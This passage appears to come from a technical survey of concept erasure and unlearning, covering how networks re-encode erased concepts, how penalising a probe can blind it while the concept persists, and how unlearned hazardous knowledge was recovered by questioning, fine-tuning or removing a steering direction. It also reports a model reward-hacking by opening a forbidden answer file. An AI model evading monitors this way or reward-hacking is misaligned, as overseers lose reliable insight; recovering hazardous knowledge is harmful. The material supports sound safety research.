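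When the projection was updated every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between updates, and a new linear probe explained at least 90% of the feature's variance. Each new erasure then cut accuracy to about 50%, well below what the core features alone allow, because the rebuilt concept shares a direction with the core features. In the example above, once the first coordinate has become c + s, deleting it deletes c as well as s.

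When the erasure was updated every 10 steps or more often, linear probes found almost no trace of the concept, yet accuracy immediately after a new erasure was 80%. The network was still using the concept in a form that linear erasure could not remove. Fel and colleagues call this form a *product code* because the concept remains only in combination with other features.

Two ReLU units are enough to show how it works. Let c and s each be 1 or −1, and let the units compute ReLU(s + c) and ReLU(s − c).

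| s | c | First unit | Second unit | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average activation is (1, 1) when s is 1 and (0, 0) when it is −1, so an eraser projects out (1, 1). All that remains is the difference between the units, which equals c + cs. It averages zero for both values of s, so no linear probe beats a constant guess. But the term cs still carries the concept, and a later layer that also receives c can recover it, because cs times c is s. (In this small case the size of the difference also gives s away, as in the earlier example of a concept that changes only the variance.)

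Ordinary ReLU layers contain such products before any erasure. Right after the first erasure, a nonlinear probe could explain 98% of the feature's variance. Repeated erasure strengthened this nonlinear code and trained the layer above to decode it. This takes longer than rebuilding a linear encoding because strengthening the code barely lowers the loss until a later layer can decode it, and learning to decode it barely helps while the code is weak. When Fel and colleagues removed the upper ReLU layer, leaving only a linear output, the network could not use the code and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

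The first of these results comes from a single training run, and the update frequency at which the network switches to a product code isn't fixed. In a second set of five runs, updating every 20 steps was enough to produce a product code after 600 to 800 steps.

The experiment suggests a test that doesn't depend on choosing the right probe. If, immediately after a new erasure, a network is still more accurate than it could be without the concept, it must have access to the concept somewhere.

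### Projection and LEACE in an image classifier

Fel and colleagues then looked for the same effects in DINOv2, a pretrained image model. The task, Waterbirds, is to sort birds into land and water species. In their version, all 2,066 training images showed land birds on land and water birds on water, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The main score was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6%.

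One experiment applied LEACE at the ninth layer and refitted it at every training step. At that layer, the original background direction scored an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe scored 0.59, both near chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. The activations for land and water backgrounds had equal means but different covariances, and the next layers turned that difference back into a linear signal. This result is consistent with the product code found in the small network, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 used exactly that code.

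At the last layer, by contrast, projection, LEACE and INLP all brought both the original direction and a new nonlinear probe close to chance. But when Fel and colleagues measured the activations just before LEACE edited them, new probes for the background still scored above 0.96. The earlier layers were still computing the concept, and LEACE was removing it at each step.

### Five levels of monitoring

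A probe can fail because the concept is gone, has moved, or has changed form. To distinguish these cases, Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original probe than the one before.

| Level | Monitor | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | A concept still encoded as it was |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
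| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | A product code |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | A code that later layers have made linear again |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The behaviour, but not what the trained model encodes |

LEACE at the ninth layer of DINOv2 passes at levels 1 and 2 and fails at levels 3 and 4. The levels don't cover every way a network might represent a concept. It might spread the concept over several tokens, or combine it with several other features at once, and Fel and colleagues expect each such form to need its own monitor.

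In Fel and colleagues' experiments on language models, level 2 was usually enough. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on number puzzles, with the answer in a file that the model was told not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When they penalised attempts that a probe for forbidden file access scored highly, the cheating almost disappeared and honest solutions rose to at least 96%. In another experiment, they used a harmfulness probe to train models to stop giving harmful answers.

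Training against a probe can use the probe's score only as a reward, which changes what the model writes, or pass gradients through the score, which also changes the activations that the probe reads. The table compares the two methods.

| Experiment | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, score as reward (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
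| Forbidden file, gradients through the score (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, gradients through the score, 400 updates (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

In the last row, the original probe ended up ranking harmful answers below safe ones, so it would have misled an auditor who relied on it. A new linear probe recovered nearly all of the signal, which shows that the concept had moved. There was little sign that the model had encoded it nonlinearly, since a nonlinear probe added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without any penalty for harm.

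These experiments show that penalizing a probe's score can disable the probe while leaving the concept almost intact. They don't show that a linear probe will usually find an erased concept, because they didn't try to remove the concept from the models' activations. A new probe also needs labelled examples, which someone has to collect from the trained model after each round of training.

### Training a model not to rely on a concept

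A model that screens job applications may have to recognise that a sentence reveals the applicant's gender. The objection is to letting gender change the score. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish *reliance*, what a model bases its output on, from what its activations or outputs contain. To reduce reliance without erasing the concept, they add a penalty to the training loss:

λ · E[(∇f(h) · v)²]

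Here f(h) is the output's score for activation h, v is the concept direction, and ∇f(h) · v measures how much the score changes if h moves slightly along v. For a linear output with weights w, the penalty is λ(w·v)². This penalty is zero when the score does not depend on the component of h along v, no matter how much the activations vary in that direction.

On Waterbirds, penalties of this kind at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. With several of them, including the one above, the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly. The model still represented the background but had stopped using it to classify birds.

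The form of the penalty affects whether training erases the concept. One variant, meant to stop the model from using the background, multiplies ∇f(h) · v by v·h, the amount of the concept in the activation. The encoder can then lower the penalty by shrinking v·h. In DINOv2, this erased the background concept, and the averages for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird.

Re-encoding can also weaken a reliance penalty. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction v fixed, the background's difference in means drifted away from v during training. Recomputing v every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. With a frozen encoder, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they penalised the difference in means and about 80% when they penalised a probe's direction. This fits the earlier finding that the direction that best detects a concept is often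 not the one to edit.

The hardest test was sycophancy in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, even though a language-model judge found fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic. Filtering the data barely reduced this effect. A reliance penalty kept sycophancy near its level before this training, while the model still gained the training's other benefits. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe still scored perfectly.

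For many purposes, this is a better goal than erasure, since it only requires that later computation not use the concept. But it is a weaker guarantee, because the concept is still present and anyone who retrains or steers the model can use it.

### Two features on one axis

Erasing a concept can also damage another concept that shares its direction. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (September 2026) using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 independent features, each present a tenth of the time. The network compresses these into four numbers, so features must share space. In most of the experiments, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis.

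If B's direction is e and A's is −e, no linear map can remove B and keep A, because any linear map that sends e to zero also sends −e to zero. Additive steering has a similar problem, since adding B's direction is the same as subtracting A's.

If the directions nearly coincide, a linear map can separate them, but at a price. Let u and v be unit vectors for A and B with cosine similarity ρ. Write u as ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·t, where t is a unit vector perpendicular to v. A map P that keeps A and deletes B has Pu = u and Pv = 0, so √(1 − ρ²)·Pt = u, and Pt has length

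1/√(1 − ρ²)

The map therefore stretches anything along t by at least this factor. The factor is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6, but 7.1 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.999, so small noise along t can become a large error.

Across 30 models with A and B on one axis, LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, but it also raised the squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. Training only the output layer to suppress B reduced the AUROC about as much, to 0.504. A's error did not change because this training left B in the compressed activation.

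Restoring one number, the bias of B's output, then brought back much of the detection. The output is ReLU(score + bias), and training had pushed the bias so low that the output was nearly always zero. For example, if B raises the score by 0.6 and A lowers it by 0.6, a bias of −1 makes the output zero for both, while a bias of −0.1 makes it 0.5 for B and zero for A. In 100 models, resetting the bias to a value saved before the suppression raised the AUROC for B from 0.505 to 0.815. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

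A stronger output does not prove recovery, though. When Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, the output grew more for the wrong feature, A, than for B. In the example with a bias of −1, the output is 0.4 for B and 1.6 for A. The AUROC for B fell to 0.159.

These results held only while the encoder was frozen. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the output layer, the length of B's direction in the activation shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the activation fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Some information survived, since a more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, but it was very faint, and adding a little noise reduced that score to 0.502.

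### Why training restores one concept and weakens another

Further training brings the unwanted concept back in the Goodfire model but nearly deletes it in the autoencoder. Samanta and colleagues traced the deletion to training on the other features. When they trained only the 15 other outputs, with no penalty on B, B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025. It stayed at exactly 0.2 when they ran the same training with B absent from the inputs, and training B's own output alone reduced it only to 0.176. B was independent of the other features, so any trace of it in their reconstructions was error, which training removed.

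The formula for W_s covers both outcomes. With squared error and independent features, E[δs] equals b − β, where b is the weight the output currently gives to the concept and β is the weight that would be best for the task. The formula then becomes

dW_s/dt = (Pw)(β − b)

A projection sets b to zero. If β is nonzero, the concept grows back until b reaches β. For the autoencoder's other outputs, β is zero, so the same equation makes B's contribution shrink. The training data alone may therefore explain why a concept returns, without the network having kept a hidden copy, or why it disappears, without an eraser having worked.

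Place names in the study by Lo and colleagues are an extreme case of the first kind, since labelling them was part of the task. The autoencoder's clean result depends on the concept being independent of everything else the model has to predict. Real concepts are seldom that independent, so they probably lie between these two cases.

### Ablation during fine-tuning

If training restores only what helps with the task, ablation should work best when the task doesn't require the concept. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which uses ablation preventively. The method projects an unwanted concept out of a model's activations while the model trains on new data, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. This is meant to control how the model generalises without changing the training data.

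*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the same kind of intervention, using a projection on the model's activations that kept broad misalignment at zero. The paper identified the subspace before fine-tuning by having the model read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Applying the same projection to the weight updates instead had almost no effect (26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7% without it). This is probably because the subspace already existed, so fine-tuning only had to make the model use it.

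The timing of the edit also mattered. Three attempts to edit the weights after the harmful fine-tuning did not remove the tendency. After the most precise edit, misalignment returned at the same steering strength as in an unedited model, and about 97% of the component that carried it had re-formed inside the subspace the edit had cleared.

The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which makes it a weaker example of selective removal. A model that learns less from bad data will naturally generalise less from it. However, the random projection changed nothing, so the effect was specific to this subspace.

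In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) kept more of the narrow behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that cause misalignment when added to a normal model and reduce it when subtracted from a misaligned one. During fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they penalised these features only when the features moved past their original values in the harmful direction. On average across six kinds of training data, such as bad financial or legal advice, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

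With prolonged training, however, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had rerouted it through other features or layers. The Goodfire formula would predict this if the blocked features still helped the model fit its training data a little, because training would then keep pushing weakly to rebuild them.

A fixed projection is also better suited to prevention than to removal, because it freezes whatever the weights contain along the deleted directions. A model that has already learned a concept keeps its old encoding, which it can use again if someone switches the projection off, whereas a model that has not yet learned the unwanted behaviour keeps its earlier, harmless state.

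Short training runs also limit the concept's return, especially if other features can substitute for it. Fel and colleagues calculated this effect in their linear model for a concept that has a correlation of 0.95 with a combination of core features. After the projection, the model first recovers performance by using both the core features and the rebuilt concept, and only later shifts the weight back to the concept. Stopping between these two phases recovers about 98% of the lost performance, with reliance on the concept at 53% of its original level. If the core features could not substitute for the concept, the same recovery would return reliance to 86%.

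## Audits of unlearned language models

Developers want to release language models that can't help anyone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Filtering the training data and retraining is expensive, so many researchers have turned to unlearning. An unlearned model often fails questions it used to answer correctly, and auditors have to find out whether it has lost the answers or only stopped giving them. Most of the models they have examined still contained many of the answers.

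### How unlearning changes the weights

Most methods use two collections of text: a *forget set* with the knowledge to remove, and a *retain set* with knowledge to keep. The oldest approach, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training. Training normally lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a text, and gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the push continues after the text has become very unlikely, and it can ruin unrelated abilities. *Gradient difference* limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

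L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts a method for training models on preferred and rejected answers, but has only rejected ones. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the text. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

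This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀, so the push weakens as the text becomes unlikely.

All these losses depend only on the model's output, so they fall as soon as the text becomes unlikely, whether the network has lost the fact or a late layer has learned to lower the answer's probability.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes activations instead. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU picks a random unit vector u and a strength c, then trains the model to move its activations on forget-set tokens to the point cu. A second term holds the activations on other text near their original values. With h for the activation and h₀ for the original model's activation, the loss is

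L = E‖h(forget) − cu‖² + α · E‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

If training met the first target exactly, every hazardous token would have the same activation at that layer, and no probe of any kind could tell one hazardous text from another. Training that falls short gives a much weaker result. Suppose it moves each activation a fraction k of the way:

h′ = (1 − k)h + k·cu

As in the LEACE family of edits, any k below 1 shrinks the differences between activations without removing them. Even complete removal happens only when the network classifies the text as hazardous, and the weights may still contain the facts.

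### WMDP and TOFU

Researchers usually test the removal of dangerous knowledge on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers asked about closely related knowledge, such as a precursor or one component of a weapon. Researchers aim to lower a model's score on WMDP while preserving its score on general tests such as MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects.

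Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on the WMDP benchmark probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They also introduced an unlearning method, CUT, which pushes activations on hazardous text along an "unlearning direction". Later papers credit the same team with RMU, a similar method. The team reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks recovered the knowledge CUT had removed. The audits test whether a low score means that the knowledge is gone.

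A low score is also a strange target for the cybersecurity part, where the usual forget set is a collection of documents. *SHRED* (2026) searched those documents for keywords from the correct answers and concluded that they could teach the answers to at most 46.1% of the questions. Some matches were accidental, such as a question about Windows passwords that matched only because its answer contained the word "special". A model that perfectly forgot only these documents could therefore still answer more than half of the questions it knew before.

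The other common benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), avoids this problem by using invented facts. In 2024, Maini and colleagues made up 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to make it forget some of the authors, often 10%. They can also fine-tune a second model on only the other 90% to see how a model behaves when it never learned the removed facts. WMDP has no such baseline unless someone trains a new model from scratch.

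### Asking better questions

The least demanding audits require only the ability to ask the model questions. An unlearned model may fail a question in the form used for training or testing but answer a different version of it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) therefore tests 25 facts on each of several topics and counts a fact as forgotten only if no version of the question reveals it. A question may name the topic and ask for the fact, give the fact and ask for the topic, or lead to the fact through clues without naming the topic. For the Challenger disaster, an auditor might ask how long after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, or which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

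In November 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft Research went further by adapting the questions they asked unlearned models (*Forgotten, or just hidden?*). Standard tests had suggested that the unlearning worked, but under adaptive questioning the models leaked the information they were meant to forget in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. UMass researchers also took part, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

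The questioning worked on the intact model 87.5% of the time, so the unlearned models' leakage rates are best judged against that figure. They leaked 83% to 96% as often as the intact model. Unlearning therefore reduced leakage by 3 to 15 percentage points against a persistent user who had no need for access to the model's weights or activations.

This is strong evidence that unlearning doesn't stop determined users, but weaker evidence about how much knowledge remains in the model. Clues in a question can help a model guess the answer, so the best comparison would be with a model that never learned the facts, which TOFU makes possible.

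### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Fine-tuning is a more powerful test than prompting. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that fine-tuning undid unlearning on TOFU considerably more than prompting did. But an auditor who fine-tunes a model on the removed facts may just be teaching it those facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing others:

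1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, and divide them at random into a training part T and a test part V.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Knowing the year of one historical event gives almost no information about the exact year of another. If training an unlearned model on the first year brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. If the facts were related, the model could have inferred the test facts from the training facts, so their return wouldn't prove that they had stayed in the weights.

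A small model shows why the test separates hiding from removing. Suppose the right answer to question i leads the wrong ones by m·kᵢ, where kᵢ is what the network stores about that question, and m is a component that all questions on the subject share. At first, m and every kᵢ are 1. Unlearning can bring the leads for questions A and B to zero in two ways:

| | Shared part m | Stored answers k_A and k_B | After retraining on A alone |
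|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 0 | 1 and 1 | Both answers return |
| Removing | 1 | 0 and 0 | Only A returns |

In the first row, changing k_A has no effect while m is zero, so training on A starts by raising m. That also restores B, because k_B is still 1. In the second row, changing m has no effect at first, so training has to rebuild k_A. The lead for B stays at zero whatever the value of m, because k_B is zero.

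Deeb and Roger state the goal in terms of information. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning method. U has fully removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

A fact has been removed from a model only if the weights after unlearning give no information about it. For instance, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. This definition is stricter than any test of activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, yet people have still extracted the knowledge from those models. So activations can lack a fact that the weights contain, and passing a probe test does not show that the fact has been removed.

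They tested RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts included the years of 20th-century events, questions from separate areas of MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They used plain text to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

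Retraining recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy on facts it had learned in its initial training, whichever unlearning method was used. This result applies to unlearning that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%.

The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which retains 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

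Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on random names and birth years, then applied unlearning to those facts. Unlearning can look more robust on facts a model recently learned through fine-tuning than on facts from its original training. TOFU's invented authors give it a clean baseline but make it less realistic, because models learn about them only through fine-tuning. A good TOFU result may therefore not carry over to real dangerous knowledge.

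The test assumes that the attacker has the model's weights or access to a fine-tuning service, and already knows many of the removed facts. These conditions are realistic when the weights are public.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

In the second part of their November 2026 study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that various teams had unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, looking inside them for the removed knowledge. The figures below come from 凤凰网's account of the study.

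In the usual WMDP test, the model picks a letter from A to D. Some unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

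This ranking test needs access to the model's probabilities but no training. It also detects knowledge that a model can recognise but not recall, which some unlearning methods leave behind. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that lowering the correct token's score was very effective at stopping a model from producing a harmful answer, but didn't stop it from recognising that answer among several options.

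The count of 14 needs some caution, because the forget documents covered the answers to at most 46.1% of the questions. If they covered a similar share of the facts a model knew, perfectly removing what they taught would still leave more than half of its correct answers. A model could therefore be among the 14 without retaining hidden knowledge of anything its developers trained it to forget. But this can't explain why some models scored near chance when they had to choose letters, since those models had also stopped giving answers that the documents never covered.

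Shone and Dunlap found two ways in which unlearning hid the models' knowledge. In the first, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger. It sets off a disturbance that spreads through the model's activations and disrupts the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way.

The second kind leaves most of the computation alone and blocks the answer near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) and TAR (which trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it) all worked this way. The right answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers, and later layers suppressed it. Some neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, or up to hundreds of times more active under TAR.

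Unlearning had moved the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only this direction in models unlearned with two methods, CUT and K-FADE, the share of questions for which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

A single direction, the same for every question, can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Removing it must have uncovered answers that the model already had, so the objection about the narrow forget documents doesn't apply. The experiment also avoids a weakness of another test, in which Shone and Dunlap recovered some of the suppressed answers by returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning. Restoring those neurons could also restore some of the original information, although so few neurons leave little room for it.

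These audits give different kinds of user different amounts of power over the model:

| Audit | Access assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Asking questions | Leakage of 72.8–84.3%, against 87.5% without unlearning |
| Shone and Dunlap, ranking | Probabilities of whole answers | In 14 of 23 models, most answers known before still ranked first |
| Shone and Dunlap, one direction removed | Activations, and probably the original model for comparison | Right answer first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47% |
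| Deeb and Roger | Fine-tuning, and many of the removed facts | At least 88% of the original accuracy |

A company that keeps its weights private can rule out the last two, and many services don't reveal the probabilities needed for the ranking test. But every service has to accept questions, so the Microsoft result is the most worrying for a model that the public can only query.

### Steering built into the weights

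The single direction in CUT and K-FADE suggests that much of what people call unlearning is closer to steering than to erasure. In a simplified form, the unlearned model computes

h′ = h + g(x)·v

where v is a fixed vector and g(x) is about 1 when the input x concerns the forbidden topic and about 0 otherwise. This is additive steering with a topic detector attached, and the weights now perform it on every run. Like any fixed shift, it destroys no information, and someone who finds a way of asking that keeps g(x) near zero never meets the shift at all.

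The first detailed look inside RMU had produced similar evidence. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post from summer 2024, describes RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" whenever the topic is hazardous. Removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence and recovered much of its hazardous knowledge.

Adding junk to a model's activations can disable the model without deleting anything, because many networks rescale the residual stream before each layer. Suppose an activation has length 10 and unlearning adds a perpendicular vector of length 100. After rescaling, the original content reaches the next layer at about a tenth of its usual size, and the layer responds mostly to the junk. Projecting out the junk restores the content to full size.

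If RMU works by steering, replacing its random vector with a different one should change the model's behavior in a different way. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports this result for Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, using a concept direction for truthfulness. Training still lowered both models' scores on WMDP, but it also made them more truthful on a separate test. A related method in the same study, RAd, raised truthfulness further for a similar amount of unlearning. The gain in truthfulness would be hard to explain if training had only deleted knowledge.

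However, a common shift isn't unique to unlearning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on any narrow subject leaves a strong bias in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from it. Finding a shift in an unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that the shift hides the knowledge. Stronger evidence comes from removing the shift and seeing the answers return.

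Training probably settles on this solution because it is the easiest way to lower the loss. The loss on the forget set rewards different outputs or activations, and the loss on the retain set penalises changes elsewhere. A single shift that depends on the topic can satisfy both, without any need to locate where the network stores each fact. The weak form of the asymmetry claim predicts this, since changing an answer takes only one effective route. The change is also easy to undo, because an auditor has only one shift to reverse.

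This weakens a common argument for the asymmetry, which cites the failures of unlearning as evidence that knowledge is hard to erase from networks. If most of these methods only steered outputs, they did not really attempt erasure, and their failures are better evidence about the training objective than about the difficulty of erasure.

Removing the junk that RMU adds to the model's activations recovered much of the knowledge, but not all of it. RMU may have erased some of the rest rather than just steering the model away from it, or the correction may have been too crude to restore it.

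### Unlearning that survives retraining

If shallow objectives are the problem, a more careful method should remove knowledge in a way that retraining can't reverse. Sondej and Yang set out to build one, and first asked why retraining on other facts restores the removed knowledge so well.

Unlearning one fact can also damage others that merely look similar. In one experiment, the weight change for unlearning that the capital of France is Paris matched the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Many weight changes could make "Paris" less likely in that sentence, including ones that erase the meaning of "capital" rather than the fact itself.

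The arithmetic of training explains the overlap. For a weight matrix with incoming activation a and outgoing gradient g, one training step of size η changes the weights by −η·g·aᵀ. On another fact with activation a′, that step changes the matrix's output by

−η(a·a′)g

so the side effect depends on how much the two activations overlap. Let a = (3, 1, 0) for France and a′ = (3, 0, 1) for Spain, where the first coordinate represents what all facts about capitals share. Then a·a is 10 and a·a′ is 9, so the step affects Spain 90% as strongly as France. If we project out the shared coordinate before computing the step, it uses (0, 1, 0) instead. It then has no effect on Spain and still affects France, though only a tenth as much, so it has to be larger.

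The shared coordinate plays the same role as m in the earlier model. When unlearning damages it, retraining on any fact about capitals repairs it, and the other facts return. Their method, *collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR), leaves the shared parts alone:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations and gradients that enter each MLP.
2. Find what is common to many texts: the mean, and the directions of greatest variation around it (the principal components).
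3. Project out the mean and 24 components from the activations, and the mean and 36 components from the gradients.
4. Compute the weight change from what is left.

The projection is the same operation as directional ablation, but here it protects the shared directions from the training step and leaves the network's own activations unchanged. CIR's loss then reduces the dot product between each MLP's output on the forget set and its original output, stopping at zero. Sondej and Yang first tried a loss based on cosine similarity, but found that a network can lower it by adding a large random vector, which is the junk problem again. The dot product rewards this less, and it did far less damage for the same amount of unlearning.

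The test of CIR on Llama-3.1-8B used the same kind of retraining on independent facts as Deeb and Roger's, for 100 epochs. Unlearning stopped when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, no competing method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point even before retraining, so the others were allowed to raise the loss by 3%. After retraining, CIR had still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best competitor on the biology questions and 30 times as much on the cybersecurity questions.

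Those multiples make the difference sound larger than it is. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a competitor whose reduction was 80 times smaller lowered it by at most 1.25 points, or about one of the 112 questions in the biology test. Dividing by such a small number makes the ratio unstable. The comparison does show that almost none of the competitor's unlearning survived, while CIR caused a lasting loss of accuracy.

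The scores after retraining are more informative. A version of CIR that used no retain set scored 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity after retraining, and the full method did better. Guessing would score 25%, so the weaker version had not removed everything. Part of the gap above 25% may come from questions that a model can answer without the knowledge. Among the cybersecurity questions where retraining raised accuracy, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions.

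Perhaps more important than the scores, unlearning that happened before general performance had dropped by 0.1% mostly survived retraining, while later unlearning was usually reversible. When Sondej and Yang let CIR damage performance by up to 1%, it achieved little additional lasting removal. They use this to explain the earlier result by Deeb and Roger, who had allowed a 5% loss. One limit concerns prediction loss and the other accuracy on retained questions, but 5% is generous by either measure.

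CIR is a counterexample to the strong claim that erasure fails. It also suggests that successful erasure requires finding the parts that are specific to a fact and changing only those. Steering doesn't need this precision. However, the test was small, with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions in one model, and Sondej and Yang say that real safety would require removing far more facts. At less than three GPU-seconds per fact, removing a million facts would take at most about 830 GPU-hours, so computing time is not an obstacle. The harder problem is that a large body of hazardous biology shares much more with legitimate biology than a hundred separate sentences do, and CIR leaves what they share unchanged.

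*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, an earlier project, supports the same idea. It describes MUDMAN, a method that combines selective weight changes with training against a simulated attacker, and reports that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%. Most of the other modifications the team tried made the results worse.

### Neurons that hide knowledge, and facts that resist removal

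Another remedy is to penalise hiding directly. *Erase or Hide?* (ICLR 2026) finds that common unlearning methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which counteract the targeted knowledge but leave it in place. They resemble the counterweights that limit the effect of ablating part of a network. If the original neurons add 5 to the right answer's lead and the new ones subtract 5, the answer disappears from the output, but further training can bring it back just by weakening the new neurons.

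The proposed method, Ssiuu, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer and penalises growth in the negative contributions, so training has to lower the positive ones. In the example, the lead can then reach zero only if the original 5 falls to zero. The penalty should prevent the kind of suppression that Shone and Dunlap found near the output of models unlearned with NPO or TAR. However, neurons can also hide a fact by disrupting the computation earlier, without directly subtracting anything from the answer.

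Some facts are also harder to unlearn than others. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict this difficulty before any unlearning by tracing the circuit behind each answer, the connected parts of the network that produce it. Easy facts depended on short pathways in the early and middle layers, while hard ones depended on longer pathways that ended close to the output. The difficulty scores based on these circuits separated easy facts from hard ones consistently across unlearning methods.

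Some facts are harder to unlearn than others, which fits the evidence that a model often combines contributions from dozens or hundreds of neurons to recall a fact. An unlearning method that removes 80% of a forget set may therefore have removed the easiest 80%, and if the knowledge is dangerous, the remaining facts could be the ones that matter. Cheng and colleagues measured how well unlearning methods worked on individual samples, but not whether the facts return after retraining. Combining their difficulty scores with Deeb and Roger's retraining test would show whether short pathways make a fact easier to remove or only easier to hide.

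## Removal planned before training, and what can be guaranteed

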